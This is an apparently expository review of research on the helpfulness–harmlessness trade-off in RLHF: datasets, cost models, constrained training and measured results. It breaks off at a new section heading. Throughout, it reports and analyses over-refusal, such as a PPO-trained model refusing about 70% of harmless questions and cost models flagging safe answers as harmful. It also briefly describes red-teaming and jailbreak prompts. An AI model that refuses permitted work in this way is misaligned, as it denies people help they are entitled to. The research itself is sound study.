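Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in the model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in the one with 52 billion.

Mixing any two tasks might lower accuracy, so "Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" also combined its helpfulness and harmlessness data with comparisons of text summaries. Large reward models trained on this mix did as well on both dialogue and summaries as models trained on each separately. The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness therefore seems unusual.

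Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, ran a similar comparison on the public release of HH-RLHF. They trained six small language models as reward models on the helpfulness data, the red-team data or both, with three runs of each. In the SmolLM2 family, mixing the two datasets lowered accuracy by about 6 points at 135 million parameters, 4 at 360 million and 1 at 1.7 billion, compared with the average of the two specialised models. The three GPT-2 models lost between 4 and 6 points with no clear trend, although results for the largest one varied a lot between runs. The mixed models had all the data the specialised ones had, so a shortage of examples can't explain the loss.

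Bai and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data may first classify the request and then score the response by the rule for that class. It would reward holding back when a request looks like an attack and cooperating when the request is ordinary. Larger models would do better because they are better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Bai and colleagues didn't look inside the models to check this conjecture.

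### Is the conflict real?

One view is that no dataset could remove the trade-off, because fully helping with a harmful request is itself harmful. Bai and colleagues lean towards this view. They write that harmlessness often acts as a constraint on helpfulness, so they expected the two to be partly opposed.

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that vague goals and poor data produce much of the apparent conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. In their view, developers usually leave ethical questions until late in development, after they have trained a model to predict text from the internet. Safety then seems to make a finished product less useful, when it should be part of what makes the product good.

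To see how other researchers treat the trade-off, they surveyed 100 papers that cite Bai and colleagues, chosen by Google Scholar's relevance ranking. They searched each paper for terms such as "trade-off", "tax" and "competing objectives". Half attributed the trade-off to safety itself rather than to oversimplified goals or low-quality data. Fewer than half were about safety, and most used the dataset as a benchmark for training methods or cited the work as background.

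The survey is good evidence that the idea spread well beyond the dataset it came from, but it doesn't show that the idea is wrong, since a common assumption may be correct. Chehbouni and colleagues accept that the two goals can conflict, and give the example of step-by-step instructions for killing someone. They complain that researchers use this real conflict to excuse other failures, such as refusing a safe question because it mentions a particular group of people.

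So the two sides disagree less about whether a conflict exists than about how many requests it affects.

#### Clearly harmful requests

When a thief asks for a shoplifting plan, the most helpful response in the ordinary sense is also the most harmful one, and better labels can't change that. But the conflict is easy to resolve, because almost everyone agrees that the model shouldn't provide the plan.

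Better training can change the quality of refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. During reinforcement learning, one model scores a response's safety and another scores its helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two scores. Explaining a refusal well and suggesting safe alternatives also raise the helpfulness score.

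Here is how that might work for the thief, with made-up scores:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A detailed plan | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| A refusal that mentions a food bank | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

Adding the helpfulness and harmlessness scores gives the plan a total nearly as high as the flat refusal's. If the scores are multiplied instead, the plan scores zero, and the policy can still raise its score a lot by refusing in a more useful way.

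Yuan and colleagues compared this method with ordinary refusal training in two models otherwise built the same way. On malicious requests, the new method raised the average helpfulness of safe responses by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. Much of that gain depends on a broader definition of helpfulness, since a flat refusal gets a 1, while a safe response can get a 2 for safety advice or a 3 for suitable alternatives. The method was also slightly less safe on malicious requests, though Yuan and colleagues found that its failures were generally less severe.

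#### Harmless requests

A shop owner's question about shoplifting involves no conflict in principle, because a full answer is both helpful and harmless. The difficulty is recognising that the request is harmless, as Tanwar and Atanasova's results show. Their reward models had to choose between two responses, and random guessing would have been right half of the time. These are the averages for each kind of training data:

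| Test | Correct choice | Red-team data only | Helpfulness data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | Refuse | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% |
| Offensive requests | Refuse | 99.0% | 18.7% | 87.0% |
| Unsafe prompts from XSTest | Refuse | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% |
| Safe prompts from XSTest that look harmful | Answer | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |

The models trained only on red-team data preferred refusals for almost every prompt, while those trained only on helpfulness data almost always preferred answers. Neither could distinguish safe prompts from unsafe ones. The models trained on both could do so to some extent. On XSTest, they preferred the refusal for 86% of the unsafe prompts and 36% of the safe ones.

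But the mixed models also chose the wrong response for 58% of the dangerous requests, so they were too lenient with many dangerous requests as well as too strict with many harmless ones. They could reduce both kinds of mistake by getting better at recognising harm. Much of the apparent trade-off in these models therefore comes from their failure to recognise harm. They have at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the experiments by Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models would do better.

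The models trained on red-team data alone also did badly on ordinary instructions. In one set of easy comparisons, they picked the better response only 18% of the time. But they beat the helpfulness models on several tests in which the more appealing response is wrong, and Tanwar and Atanasova interpret this as a sign of robustness. A simpler explanation is that these models prefer whichever response looks less helpful, which happens to be the right choice in tests designed to catch the opposite preference.

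#### Borderline requests

A thief and a shop owner may both ask, "How do shoplifters get past security tags?" Better labels can't help a model tell them apart, because their messages are identical. Some of the trade-off therefore comes from missing information about the user and would remain even with perfect training data.

A model can still do better than either giving full instructions or refusing. It could explain in general terms how tags work and where shops tend to place them badly, which would help a shop owner more than a thief. In the controlled comparison by Yuan and colleagues, the new method made responses to such dual-use requests safer and slightly more helpful. Human reviewers then compared the two models on 2,000 requests related to illegal behaviour, some of them harmless. They rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, against 87% for the model with refusal training.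 They found the new model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

At least some of the trade-off under refusal training was therefore avoidable. But Yuan and colleagues changed what the training rewarded without changing the quality of the data, so their results can't show how much of the trade-off came from poor data.

How heavily developers weight harmlessness also matters. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for sexually explicit writing. The model flatly refused when harmlessness had a weight of 0.8, but with equal weights it declined to write anything explicit and offered a romantic scene instead. This is only one example, but the second response seems better for most users and hardly less safe.

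*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests models on benign, dual-use and malicious versions of the same task. Some models' abstract answers were still unsafe, and some models changed their behaviour after a minor rewording. Others identified that an answer needed limits but didn't keep to them. A single balance between safety and helpfulness can't explain all of these failures, since a model whose behaviour reverses after a rewording isn't balancing the two consistently.

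### What happens when the data changes?

If the data causes much of the trade-off, changing the data while keeping the training method the same should change the trade-off too.

In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) tested one flaw in HH-RLHF. Workers judged helpfulness only on ordinary requests and harmlessness only on attacks. The type of request and the goal of the judgment therefore always go together, and a reward model can't separate their effects on the labels. A cautious response may have won because the worker cared about harm, or because cautious responses suit that type of request.

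To separate the goal from the type of request, they used a version of the dataset with synthetic labels that other researchers had added for the missing combinations, such as which response to an attack is more helpful. They trained reward models that received the goal as an input, and varied how often the goal matched the type of request, from always, as in the original dataset, to half the time.

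When each type of conversation always came with the same goal in the training data, the models did well on new pairs of the same kind. On pairs with the other goal, their accuracy was just under 55%, barely better than guessing. For example, they couldn't judge the helpfulness of a response to an attack, even when told to. Accuracy on these pairs improved as the training data included more of them.

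Two changes to the model's design also improved on the basic model. The first used a shared representation of the text with a separate scoring layer for each goal. The second added a penalty if another network could guess the goal from that representation. Neither solved the problem when the training data had no mismatched pairs.

This is strong evidence that the way Anthropic collected the data limits what a reward model can learn about the two goals. HH-RLHF also can't show how often the goals conflict, because no worker judged the same pair for both. The added labels are synthetic, though, and better predictions for both goals don't mean that the goals agree. For example, a reward model could learn that a detailed shoplifting plan is both the more helpful and the more harmful response.

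Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, compared whole datasets. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one goal with DPO, and measured the effect on a second goal before training the model for that goal too. Their measure is the share of held-out pairs in which training made the model favour the chosen response more than before. A result of 50% means no overall change.

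| Dataset | First goal | Result for the other goal after the first stage | Result for the first goal, before and after the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | 38.1% | 67.0%, then 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | 41.1% | 66.1%, then 55.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 51.4% | 95.6%, then 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | 73.5% | 67.3%, then 57.4% |

The same model and method produced a trade-off with HH-RLHF but, at this stage, not with PKU-SafeRLHF. Training on HH-RLHF for either goal made the model worse at the other, much as Bai and colleagues had found in reward models. With PKU-SafeRLHF, training for harmlessness left helpfulness almost unchanged, and training for helpfulness made the model considerably better at harmlessness.

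The two datasets have different prompts, responses and instructions to workers, so the comparison doesn't establish that PKU-SafeRLHF is simply better data. Many of the harmlessness pairs that Bhandari and colleagues took from PKU-SafeRLHF contain a refusal and a clearly unsafe response, which makes the preference easy to learn. They also report that the chosen responses in their helpfulness pairs were mostly benign. If so, workers in those pairs rarely preferred a harmful response because it was more helpful, which is when the two goals conflict.

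The last row of the table also shows that the conflict remained. When harmlessness training came second, the helpfulness result fell by about 10 points, nearly as much as with HH-RLHF.

Bhandari and colleagues found hardly any direct opposition between the goals. In the second stage of training, the parameter changes that improved performance on the new goal were almost at right angles to those that would have improved performance on the old one, so they neither advanced the old goal nor directly reversed it. They also found no pairs in their HH-RLHF training data that appeared in both halves with opposite labels, and less than 1% of the prompts appeared in both halves. The damage to the first goal may therefore come from the model drifting as it trains on different kinds of text.

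Tanwar and Atanasova found evidence to the contrary. About half of the internal units, or neurons, that were most active in their helpfulness reward model were also among the most active in their red-team reward model. Copying the activity of these shared neurons into a mixed model tended to shift its safety test results in opposite directions, depending on which of the two models the activity came from, but had almost no effect on its helpfulness test results. Both findings could be right, because Tanwar and Atanasova studied small reward models rather than an 8-billion-parameter chatbot.

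### Can separate training avoid the trade-off?

If mixing the two goals causes interference, developers could train for each one separately and combine the results afterwards. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tried this with PKU-SafeRLHF in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*. They used DPO to train four copies of a model, one each to be helpful, unhelpful, harmless and harmful. The unhelpful and harmful copies learned from the same pairs with the labels reversed.

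A model's parameters are a long list of numbers, so one model can be subtracted from another. The difference between two opposite copies is what they call a preference vector:

```
v_helpful  = θ(helpful)  - θ(unhelpful)
v_harmless = θ(harmless) - θ(harmful)

final model = θ(base) + a × v_helpful + b × v_harmless
```

The multipliers a and b set the strength of each preference. A developer can change them in seconds without further training, for example to make a model for children more cautious. Liang and colleagues set both to 1 for their main tests and compared the result with several other methods. The first two columns of scores below come from models trained to judge each quality, and the last column covers harmless factual questions.

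| Method, with Llama-3.1-8B | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusals of harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soup | 1.81 | 5.57 | 18.9% |
| Safe RLHF | 1.58 | 5.44 | 21.2% |
| BFPO | 0.74 | -1.59 | 6.5% |
| Preference vectors, trained with DPO | 2.00 | 3.25 | 10.1% |
| Preference vectors, trained with PPO | 2.47 | 5.93 | 69.8% |

Reward Soup also trains a model for each goal and then combines them, but it uses reinforcement learning and averages the models' parameters. Safe RLHF trains for helpfulness under a limit on harm, and BFPO is a variant of DPO that ranks responses by both helpfulness and harmlessness.

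Compared with Reward Soup and Safe RLHF, the DPO version was more helpful and refused fewer harmless questions, but it was less harmless, so it balanced the two goals differently without removing the trade-off. It beat BFPO on both scores, though with somewhat more refusals. When people ranked responses from four methods, the results were similar. Preference vectors won 77.5% of the comparisons for helpfulness, far more than any other method, but only 52.2% for harmlessness, behind Reward Soup at 58.6% and Safe RLHF at 55.0%. This test used only about 100 questions.

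Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully resolve conflicts between goals. When they added a third vector, for emotionally supportive counselling, to a smaller model, its helpfulness score fell from 1.39 to 1.04 and its harmlessness score from 3.59 to 2.91. Both scores were still well above the base model's.

The last row of the table gives the best evidence of where over-refusal comes from. Liang and colleagues kept the same dataset and the same way of combining models, but replaced DPO with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that requires a separate reward model. Both quality scores went up, yet the model refused about 70% of harmless questions instead of 10%. The training method can therefore matter a great deal even when the preference data stays the same. Neither score reflected the increase in refusals, so a developer who relied on them would have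 picked the model that refused most often.

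## How can a dataset record harm separately from preference?

When a worker marks a detailed shoplifting plan as worse than a vague tip, the comparison doesn't show that both would help a thief. Absolute harm labels, which are assigned to each response separately, record this.

Separate safety labels are older than HH-RLHF. For the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), people tried to provoke a chatbot and tagged each of its responses as safe or unsafe. Three other annotators checked the tags. *LaMDA* (2022) describes safety classifiers with adjustable thresholds, trained on labelled responses.

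Three related projects at Peking University, BeaverTails, Safe RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, collected labels and comparisons for the same responses. Workers ranked the responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Label first, then rank twice

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure, which Dai and colleagues also followed. In the first stage, a worker reads a question with one response and checks the pair against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violation, self-harm and theft. The response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any category.

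The worker judges the question and the response together, so a response to a harmful question can still be safe. In one example, the question is how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. Alpaca-7B, the small chatbot that all three projects started from, advised distracting the employees and planning an escape route. A later model gave a safe response, saying that stealing is illegal and can have serious consequences.

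In the second stage, a worker sees several responses to one prompt, with their safety labels, and ranks them twice. The helpfulness ranking ignores harm. Ji and colleagues give the example of step-by-step instructions for making methamphetamine, which would rank high for helpfulness and very low for harmlessness. For the shoplifting pair, the record would look like this:

| Judgment | Vague tip | Detailed plan |
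|---|---|---|
| Safety label | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| More helpful | | Yes |
| Less harmful | Yes | |

HH-RLHF would record only that the tip was chosen. *PKU-SafeRLHF* prints a real pair of unsafe responses to a user who asks how to break into a government database. Both recommend sending deceptive emails, and the longer one was rated more helpful.

In BeaverTails, the harmlessness ranking depends partly on the safety labels, because a safe response must always rank above an unsafe one. When only one response in a pair is safe, the labels determine the ranking. The ranking adds information only when both responses are safe or both are unsafe, and in the second case it records which is less harmful. A wrong label also produces a wrong ranking, unless the worker notices the error and flags it for the researchers.

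| | BeaverTails, larger release | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 16,851 | About 44,600 |
| Responses with safety labels | 99,734 | About 265,000 |
| Pairs compared | 361,903 | About 166,800 |
| Harm categories | 14 | 19 |
| Severity levels | None | 3 |
| Who labelled | People | People, with suggestions from GPT-4 |

BeaverTails has over 330,000 labels, a figure that papers often give as the size of the dataset. It has far fewer responses, because more than three workers labelled each one on average.

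PKU-SafeRLHF expands the old list of 14 harm categories to 19. It adds cybercrime, copyright, human trafficking and environmental damage, among others, but no longer has separate categories for child abuse, self-harm or terrorism. Some categories overlap heavily (economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55), so the overall safe or unsafe label is easier to interpret than the category.

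### Three levels of severity

An "unsafe" label does not distinguish a tip for shoplifters from a plan for a massacre. PKU-SafeRLHF therefore also records how severe the harm is. The shares in this table come from *PKU-SafeRLHF* and cover only unsafe responses.

| Level | Typical effect | What it takes to deal with it | Example from economic crime | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort or a limited social effect | Simple personal measures | Leaving a restaurant without paying | 13.5% |
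| Moderate | Serious harm to individuals, possibly death | Government or professional help | A false investment scheme | 72.5% |
| Severe | Large-scale harm to groups | National or international resources | An organised attack on a country's financial system | 14% |

The harm levels depend heavily on how many people could suffer, so helping someone commit a single murder would normally count as moderate. The annotation guide's ratings don't always match its definitions. It defines minor harm as harm that doesn't break the law, but it gives that rating to a response that suggests luring a classmate into an alley and beating him with an iron rod.

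Severity levels partly answer the complaint by Chehbouni and colleagues that HH-RLHF gives trivial and violent requests the same weight. But they can't replace the ranking, because the vague tip and the detailed plan would probably both count as minor harm, and only a comparison records that the plan is worse. The guide tells annotators to rank two responses that share a severity level unless their content is very similar.

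The main use of the severity labels so far is in a filter that PKU-SafeRLHF introduced to screen conversations. The filter caught 94% of unsafe responses, but it assigned the correct severity level to only 64% of severe cases, 85% of moderate ones and 47% of minor ones. The cost model described below doesn't use severity.

### Single questions instead of attacks

Anthropic's workers attacked a model over several turns and could adapt to its replies, while the Peking University datasets contain single questions. For BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues took most of the prompts from the first messages in Anthropic's attack transcripts and a second collection, and added context where a question was too short to make sense.

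Two language models wrote 77.6% of the prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF. The researchers gave the models 30 example questions for each category of harm, along with safety guidelines to violate, and had them write three questions of increasing severity. A model then lengthened many of the questions by inventing a reason for asking. For example, it opened a question about secretly dumping industrial wastewater with a complaint about the cost of treating it.

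Single questions avoid one problem with HH-RLHF, where most comparisons follow an earlier response that a worker selected for being harmful. But they can't teach a model how to recover after giving bad advice. The invented motives may also make the data too easy, because a user who announces a plan to poison their boss is easier to recognise than one who asks about dosages without saying why.

Dai and colleagues used some red-teaming to add prompts between rounds of training. Some attacks asked the model to play a role or to list the advantages of something harmful. Others exposed responses that refused a request but still partly answered it. When a researcher asked for the ideal murder weapon, the first-round model declined, compared knives with firearms, and then declined again. A phrase-matching test would count this as a refusal, but a worker who reads the whole response can label it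 unsafe.

### How a cost model gets its zero

The scores of an ordinary reward model have no zero point. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained fixes this by adding the safety labels to the loss. It gives each response a cost C, where higher means more harmful. For a pair of responses, the loss has three terms:

```
cost loss = -log σ( C(worse) - C(better) )      comparison
            -log σ( s(worse)  × C(worse) )      label of the more harmful response
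            -log σ( s(better) × C(better) )     label of the less harmful response

s = +1 for a harmful response, -1 for a safe one
```

The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, with harmfulness in place of preference. It shrinks as the more harmful response's cost rises above the other's. Each of the other two terms concerns one response, and shrinks as that response's cost rises above zero if it is harmful or falls below zero if it is safe.

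Dai and colleagues show that the label terms are also Bradley-Terry comparisons. They imagine a borderline response, exactly between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. Labelling the plan "harmful" ranks it as worse than the borderline response, and labelling a refusal "safe" ranks it as better. Nobody has to write the borderline response, because the formula uses only its cost. Rho and Lee's "neither" option, which has a score of 0, serves as the same kind of reference point for ordinary preferences.

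This makes a response's cost meaningful without comparing it to another response's. The model's probability that a response with cost C is harmful is σ(C), so a cost of 0 means 50%, a cost of 2 means 88%, and a cost of -0.5 means 38%.

The benefit is clearest when both responses are harmful. Suppose an early version of the cost model gives the shoplifting plan a cost of 2.0 and the tip a cost of -0.5. It has ranked them correctly but put the tip on the safe side of the border. Raising both costs by 1 corrects this without changing the gap:

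| Term | Costs of 2.0 and -0.5 | Costs of 3.0 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Label of the plan | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Label of the tip | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Total | 1.18 | 0.60 |

The change leaves the comparison term at 0.08, so training on comparisons alone would not encourage it. With the labels included, the change cuts the total loss by almost half.

Labels also help rank responses that nobody compared. If annotators compare the tip only with the plan, and a refusal only with another refusal, the comparisons don't show whether the tip is worse than the refusal. The labels place the tip above zero and the refusal below it. The cost model still has to generalise to new responses, but it has labelled examples on both sides of zero.

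From the second round on, Dai and colleagues added a small penalty on the square of the cost to stabilize training. *PKU-SafeRLHF* prints the loss with only the two label terms. This is probably a mistake, since the surrounding text describes adding the labels to the comparison loss.

On held-out data, the three cost models that Dai and colleagues trained put 85% to 96% of responses on the correct side of zero but ranked only 74% to 76% of pairs correctly. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, people graded the safety of responses from several models, and the cost crossed zero at about the grade where they stopped calling responses unsafe. So zero roughly marks the boundary people draw between safe and unsafe responses, but the ranking within each side is less reliable.

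### Training under a limit on harm

With helpfulness and harm in separate models, a developer can treat harm as a limit rather than as one more thing to average in. Dai and colleagues call their method Safe RLHF. It trains the policy to solve this problem:

```
maximise    average reward
subject to  average cost ≤ limit
```

The reward model learns only from the helpfulness rankings, so it may score the detailed shoplifting plan above a refusal. The cost model has to stop the policy from producing the plan. The training program combines the two with a multiplier λ, and trains the policy to raise

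```
reward - λ × cost
```

The program keeps a running average of the cost of the policy's responses. When the average is above the limit, it raises λ, which makes harm more expensive. When the average is below the limit, it lowers λ, and helpfulness counts for more. The rule is

```
log λ(new) = log λ + α × λ × (average cost - limit)
```

where α sets the speed. In the later rounds α was 0.04. If λ is 1 and the average cost is 2 points above the limit, λ rises to about 1.08. If the average is 2 points below the limit, λ falls to about 0.92. Each change is small, but the program makes many of them.

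A made-up example shows why the multiplier needs to adjust. Suppose that a thief and a shop owner each ask about shoplifting, in messages that make their purposes clear:

| Request | Response | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief's | Detailed plan | 3 | 2 |
| Thief's | Refusal | -1 | -4 |
| Shop owner's | Full answer | 2 | -1 |
| Shop owner's | Refusal | -1 | -4 |

With λ at 0.5, the plan scores 2 and the refusal scores 1, so the policy learns to help the thief. With λ at 0.8, the refusal outscores the plan 2.2 to 1.4, while the full answer to the shop owner still outscores a refusal 2.8 to 2.2. With λ at 2, the policy refuses both people, because the answer to the shop owner scores 4 and a refusal scores 7.

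Over-refusal can occur here even though the cost model correctly labels the shop owner's answer as safe. The policy is still rewarded for lowering cost below zero, so it gains by making a safe response even safer. A suitable multiplier λ reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Setting the cost limit lower than necessary strengthens the effect because λ then stays high for longer. Dai and colleagues used a limit of 0 in the first round and -3 in the other two.

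### What the experiments found

#### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

In each round, Dai and colleagues trained new reward and cost models on fresh labels and rankings, then trained the policy. Over the three rounds, they cut the share of harmful responses from about 53% to under 3%.

They also had people and GPT-4 compare the original Alpaca-7B with the final model, and converted the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. In the human comparisons, the final model scored 364 points higher for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 89% and 80% of direct comparisons. In GPT-4's comparisons, the gains were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

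The model improved on both counts, which would be unexpected if one simply traded off against the other. But Alpaca-7B was a weak starting point, so both had plenty of room to improve. Every round also added new data, including prompts from attacks on the previous model, so we can't tell from the overall gain how much the constraint contributed.

#### Adaptive and fixed weights

The comparison with fixed weights is a better test of the constraint. Dai and colleagues used the reward and cost models from the first round to train policies on reward - ν × cost, with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared each policy's responses with those of Alpaca-7B.

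The two lowest and three highest weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results but still did worse than Safe RLHF on the two qualities together.

In theory, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value should favour the same policy, so seven trials don't rule out an equally good fixed weight. In practice, the adaptive multiplier saves developers from having to search for that weight. They have to choose a limit instead, but a limit on average cost is easier to interpret than the relative weight of two scores.

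#### Rankings and classifiers

Ji and colleagues tested whether the harmlessness rankings were worth collecting. For two of their policies, they replaced the cost model with 14 classifiers, one for each category of harm. They also trained one policy on a single ranking that mixed helpfulness and harmlessness, and another on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 judged how often each policy beat Alpaca-7B.

| Source of the harm signal | Adaptive multiplier | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
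|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and harmlessness rankings | Yes | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| Highest of 14 classifier probabilities | Yes | 74.00% | 64.50% |
| Average of 14 classifier probabilities | Yes | 69.43% | 59.07% |
| One mixed ranking | No | 65.07% | 68.64% |
| HH-RLHF | No | 64.93% | 66.21% |

The average did worse than the highest probability, perhaps partly because averaging gives a low score to a response that is harmful in only one category. If the theft classifier gives the shoplifting plan 98% and the other 13 classifiers give it 0%, the highest probability is 98% but the average is only 7%. Ji and colleagues also note that a response flagged in several categories isn't necessarily more harmful than one flagged in a single category.

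Both classifier versions did much worse than the cost model. A classifier may assign the tip and the plan almost the same probability of being harmful, so the policy gains little by moving from one to the other. A ranking records which of the two is more harmful. Dai and colleagues got a similar result with a single safety classifier, using its raw output instead of a probability, so the 14-way split can't fully explain the gap.

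The last two rows of the table are harder to interpret because those policies differ from Safe RLHF in both data and training method, and either could account for the gap. The HH-RLHF policy was also trained on conversations but was tested on single questions. According to Ji and colleagues, it often declined to answer or gave too little detail.

#### One preference or two

PKU-SafeRLHF contains both separate rankings and a single overall preference for the same responses, so the two can be compared more closely. Its makers trained three small models on each version and measured how often each trained model beat the model it started from.

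| Starting model | Helpfulness, single preference | Helpfulness, separate | Harmlessness, single preference | Harmlessness, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate preferences did better in all six comparisons. The gains in harmlessness were between 5 and 6 percentage points for Alpaca2 and Alpaca3 but only 0.4 for Alpaca1, the original Alpaca-7B. The responses were the same, so differences in the text can't explain the results.

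The training method still differed. The single-preference models were trained with ordinary RLHF, while the others were trained with Safe RLHF, which uses a cost model and multiplier. The experiment supports combining separate rankings, safety labels and constrained training, but it doesn't show how much each contributed. A run with separate rankings and a fixed weight in place of the multiplier, or with separate rankings but no safety labels, would have helped distinguish their effects.

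All of these experiments used single-turn prompts and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged the comparisons with fixed weights and classifiers, and it may share some of the trained models' preferences, such as one for long, polite refusals. None of the win rates directly measures over-refusal. When Liang and colleagues tested Safe RLHF on a newer 8-billion-parameter model, the model refused about a fifth of harmless questions.

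### An average can hide serious failures

Dai and colleagues first wrote down a stricter goal, that no response to any prompt should have a cost above zero. They replaced it with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every possible response.

Very safe responses can then offset harmful ones. If 90 of 100 responses have a cost of -4 and the other 10 have a cost of 6, the average is -3. That meets the limit from the later rounds, even though one response in ten is clearly harmful.

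*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF also offers no formal guarantee that the finished model meets even the average limit, because it only estimates the cost from samples. The paper proposes a statistical method that gives this guarantee with high probability. The guarantee still concerns an average, so it would allow the ten harmful responses in the example.

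*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs instead. The method sorts the costs of the new policy's responses from lowest to highest, does the same for the starting model, and compares the two lists position by position. Training rewards the new policy for having a lower cost at each position. Developers can give more weight to the highest costs, which belong to the most harmful responses.

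They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, using BeaverTails data. Their cost model then judged the responses to test prompts:

| Training | Share of responses judged safe |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers only | 55% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% |
| Whole distribution, all positions weighted equally | 92% |
| Whole distribution, weight on one position | 88% |
| Whole distribution, weight on the highest costs | 97% |

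Four other weightings reached 94% to 96%. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that constraining the distribution improves safety, but two of their seven versions did no better than Safe RLHF, and the version that reached 97% was less helpful. The same cost model guided training and scored the results, so a policy could have raised its score by exploiting the cost model's mistakes.

For a more independent check, they had GPT-4o-mini compare responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training. Safe RLHF beat the fine-tuned starting model in 68% of comparisons and lost 12%, with the rest tied. This supports the earlier finding that Safe RLHF works, with a different model and different prompts. The new method had a smaller advantage over Safe RLHF. The version that puts weight on the highest costs won 29% of comparisons and lost 25%, a difference that could easily be due to variation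 between training runs.

Another approach, described in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), leaves the chatbot unchanged and balances reward against cost while it writes its response, rather than during training. The paper also describes SafeDPO as a way to pursue the Safe RLHF goal without reinforcement learning.

### Would labels alone be better?

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue that comparisons damage the cost model and that it should learn from safety labels alone, which is the opposite of what Ji and colleagues concluded.

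They argue that when both responses in a pair are safe, the comparison term pushes up the cost of the slightly less safe one, and that enough of this pressure could push that cost above zero. Five responses give 10 comparisons but only 5 labels, and the imbalance grows with the number of responses.

The argument is weaker against the loss printed in Dai and colleagues' paper. Each pair adds one comparison term and a label term for each response, so five responses, which form 10 pairs, give 10 comparison terms and 20 label terms. The two kinds of term also don't have to conflict, since costs of -3 and -5 rank two safe responses while keeping both below zero. The loss doesn't force a model to make the mistake, though a real model might still make it because it can't set every cost freely.

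Pandit and colleagues also had people check 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model. People confirmed at least 714 as safe, but the Safe RLHF cost model classified only 94 as safe, and people agreed with 86 of those. The cost model must have flagged at least 628 safe responses as harmful. One of their examples is a response that refused to help someone obtain government secrets and contained the words "dangerous and unethical".

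This is very hard to reconcile with the 85% to 96% accuracy that Dai and colleagues measured. The prompts were different, and many were jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. The cost model may also depend heavily on particular words, as Pandit and colleagues believe. But an error rate this high could equally come from a different input format or a misplaced threshold. Someone would need to run the same cost model on both test sets to find out.

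Their replacement is a classifier that they trained on 2,500 labelled responses. They also fixed the multiplier and applied the penalty only when the average cost exceeds the limit:

```
maximise  average reward - λ × max(0, average cost - limit)
```

Once the average is low enough, the policy gains nothing by becoming more cautious, which removes one cause of over-refusal in Safe RLHF. "Certifiable" in the title refers to a proof that, if λ is large enough, the best policy under this formula can exceed the limit only slightly. For rewards of up to 10 points and an allowed excess of 0.1, λ would have to be at least 100. In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate value and acknowledge that the constraint still applies to the average rather than to each response.

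People compared the resulting policy with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts, including jailbreaks. Counting each tie as half a win, the new policy won 54% of comparisons for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness. These gains are modest, but they are more convincing than a score from either cost model because people judged the responses.

These two experiments don't show that labels alone are better than labels with rankings. Pandit and colleagues changed the loss, the training data, the underlying model and the penalty at once, and their data included the kind of jailbreak prompts used in the test. The classifiers that did badly in Ji and colleagues' experiment were also trained on different labels. Neither experiment trained two cost models on the same responses with the comparison term as the only difference.

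The result also depends on how "unsafe" is defined. Pandit and colleagues label a response unsafe if it contains information that could assist malicious use, whatever the user's purpose. By that rule, a list of common shoplifting methods is unsafe even when a shop owner asks for it. A cost model that learned the labels perfectly would therefore penalise the answer.

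## Are absolute harm labels more reliable than comparisons?

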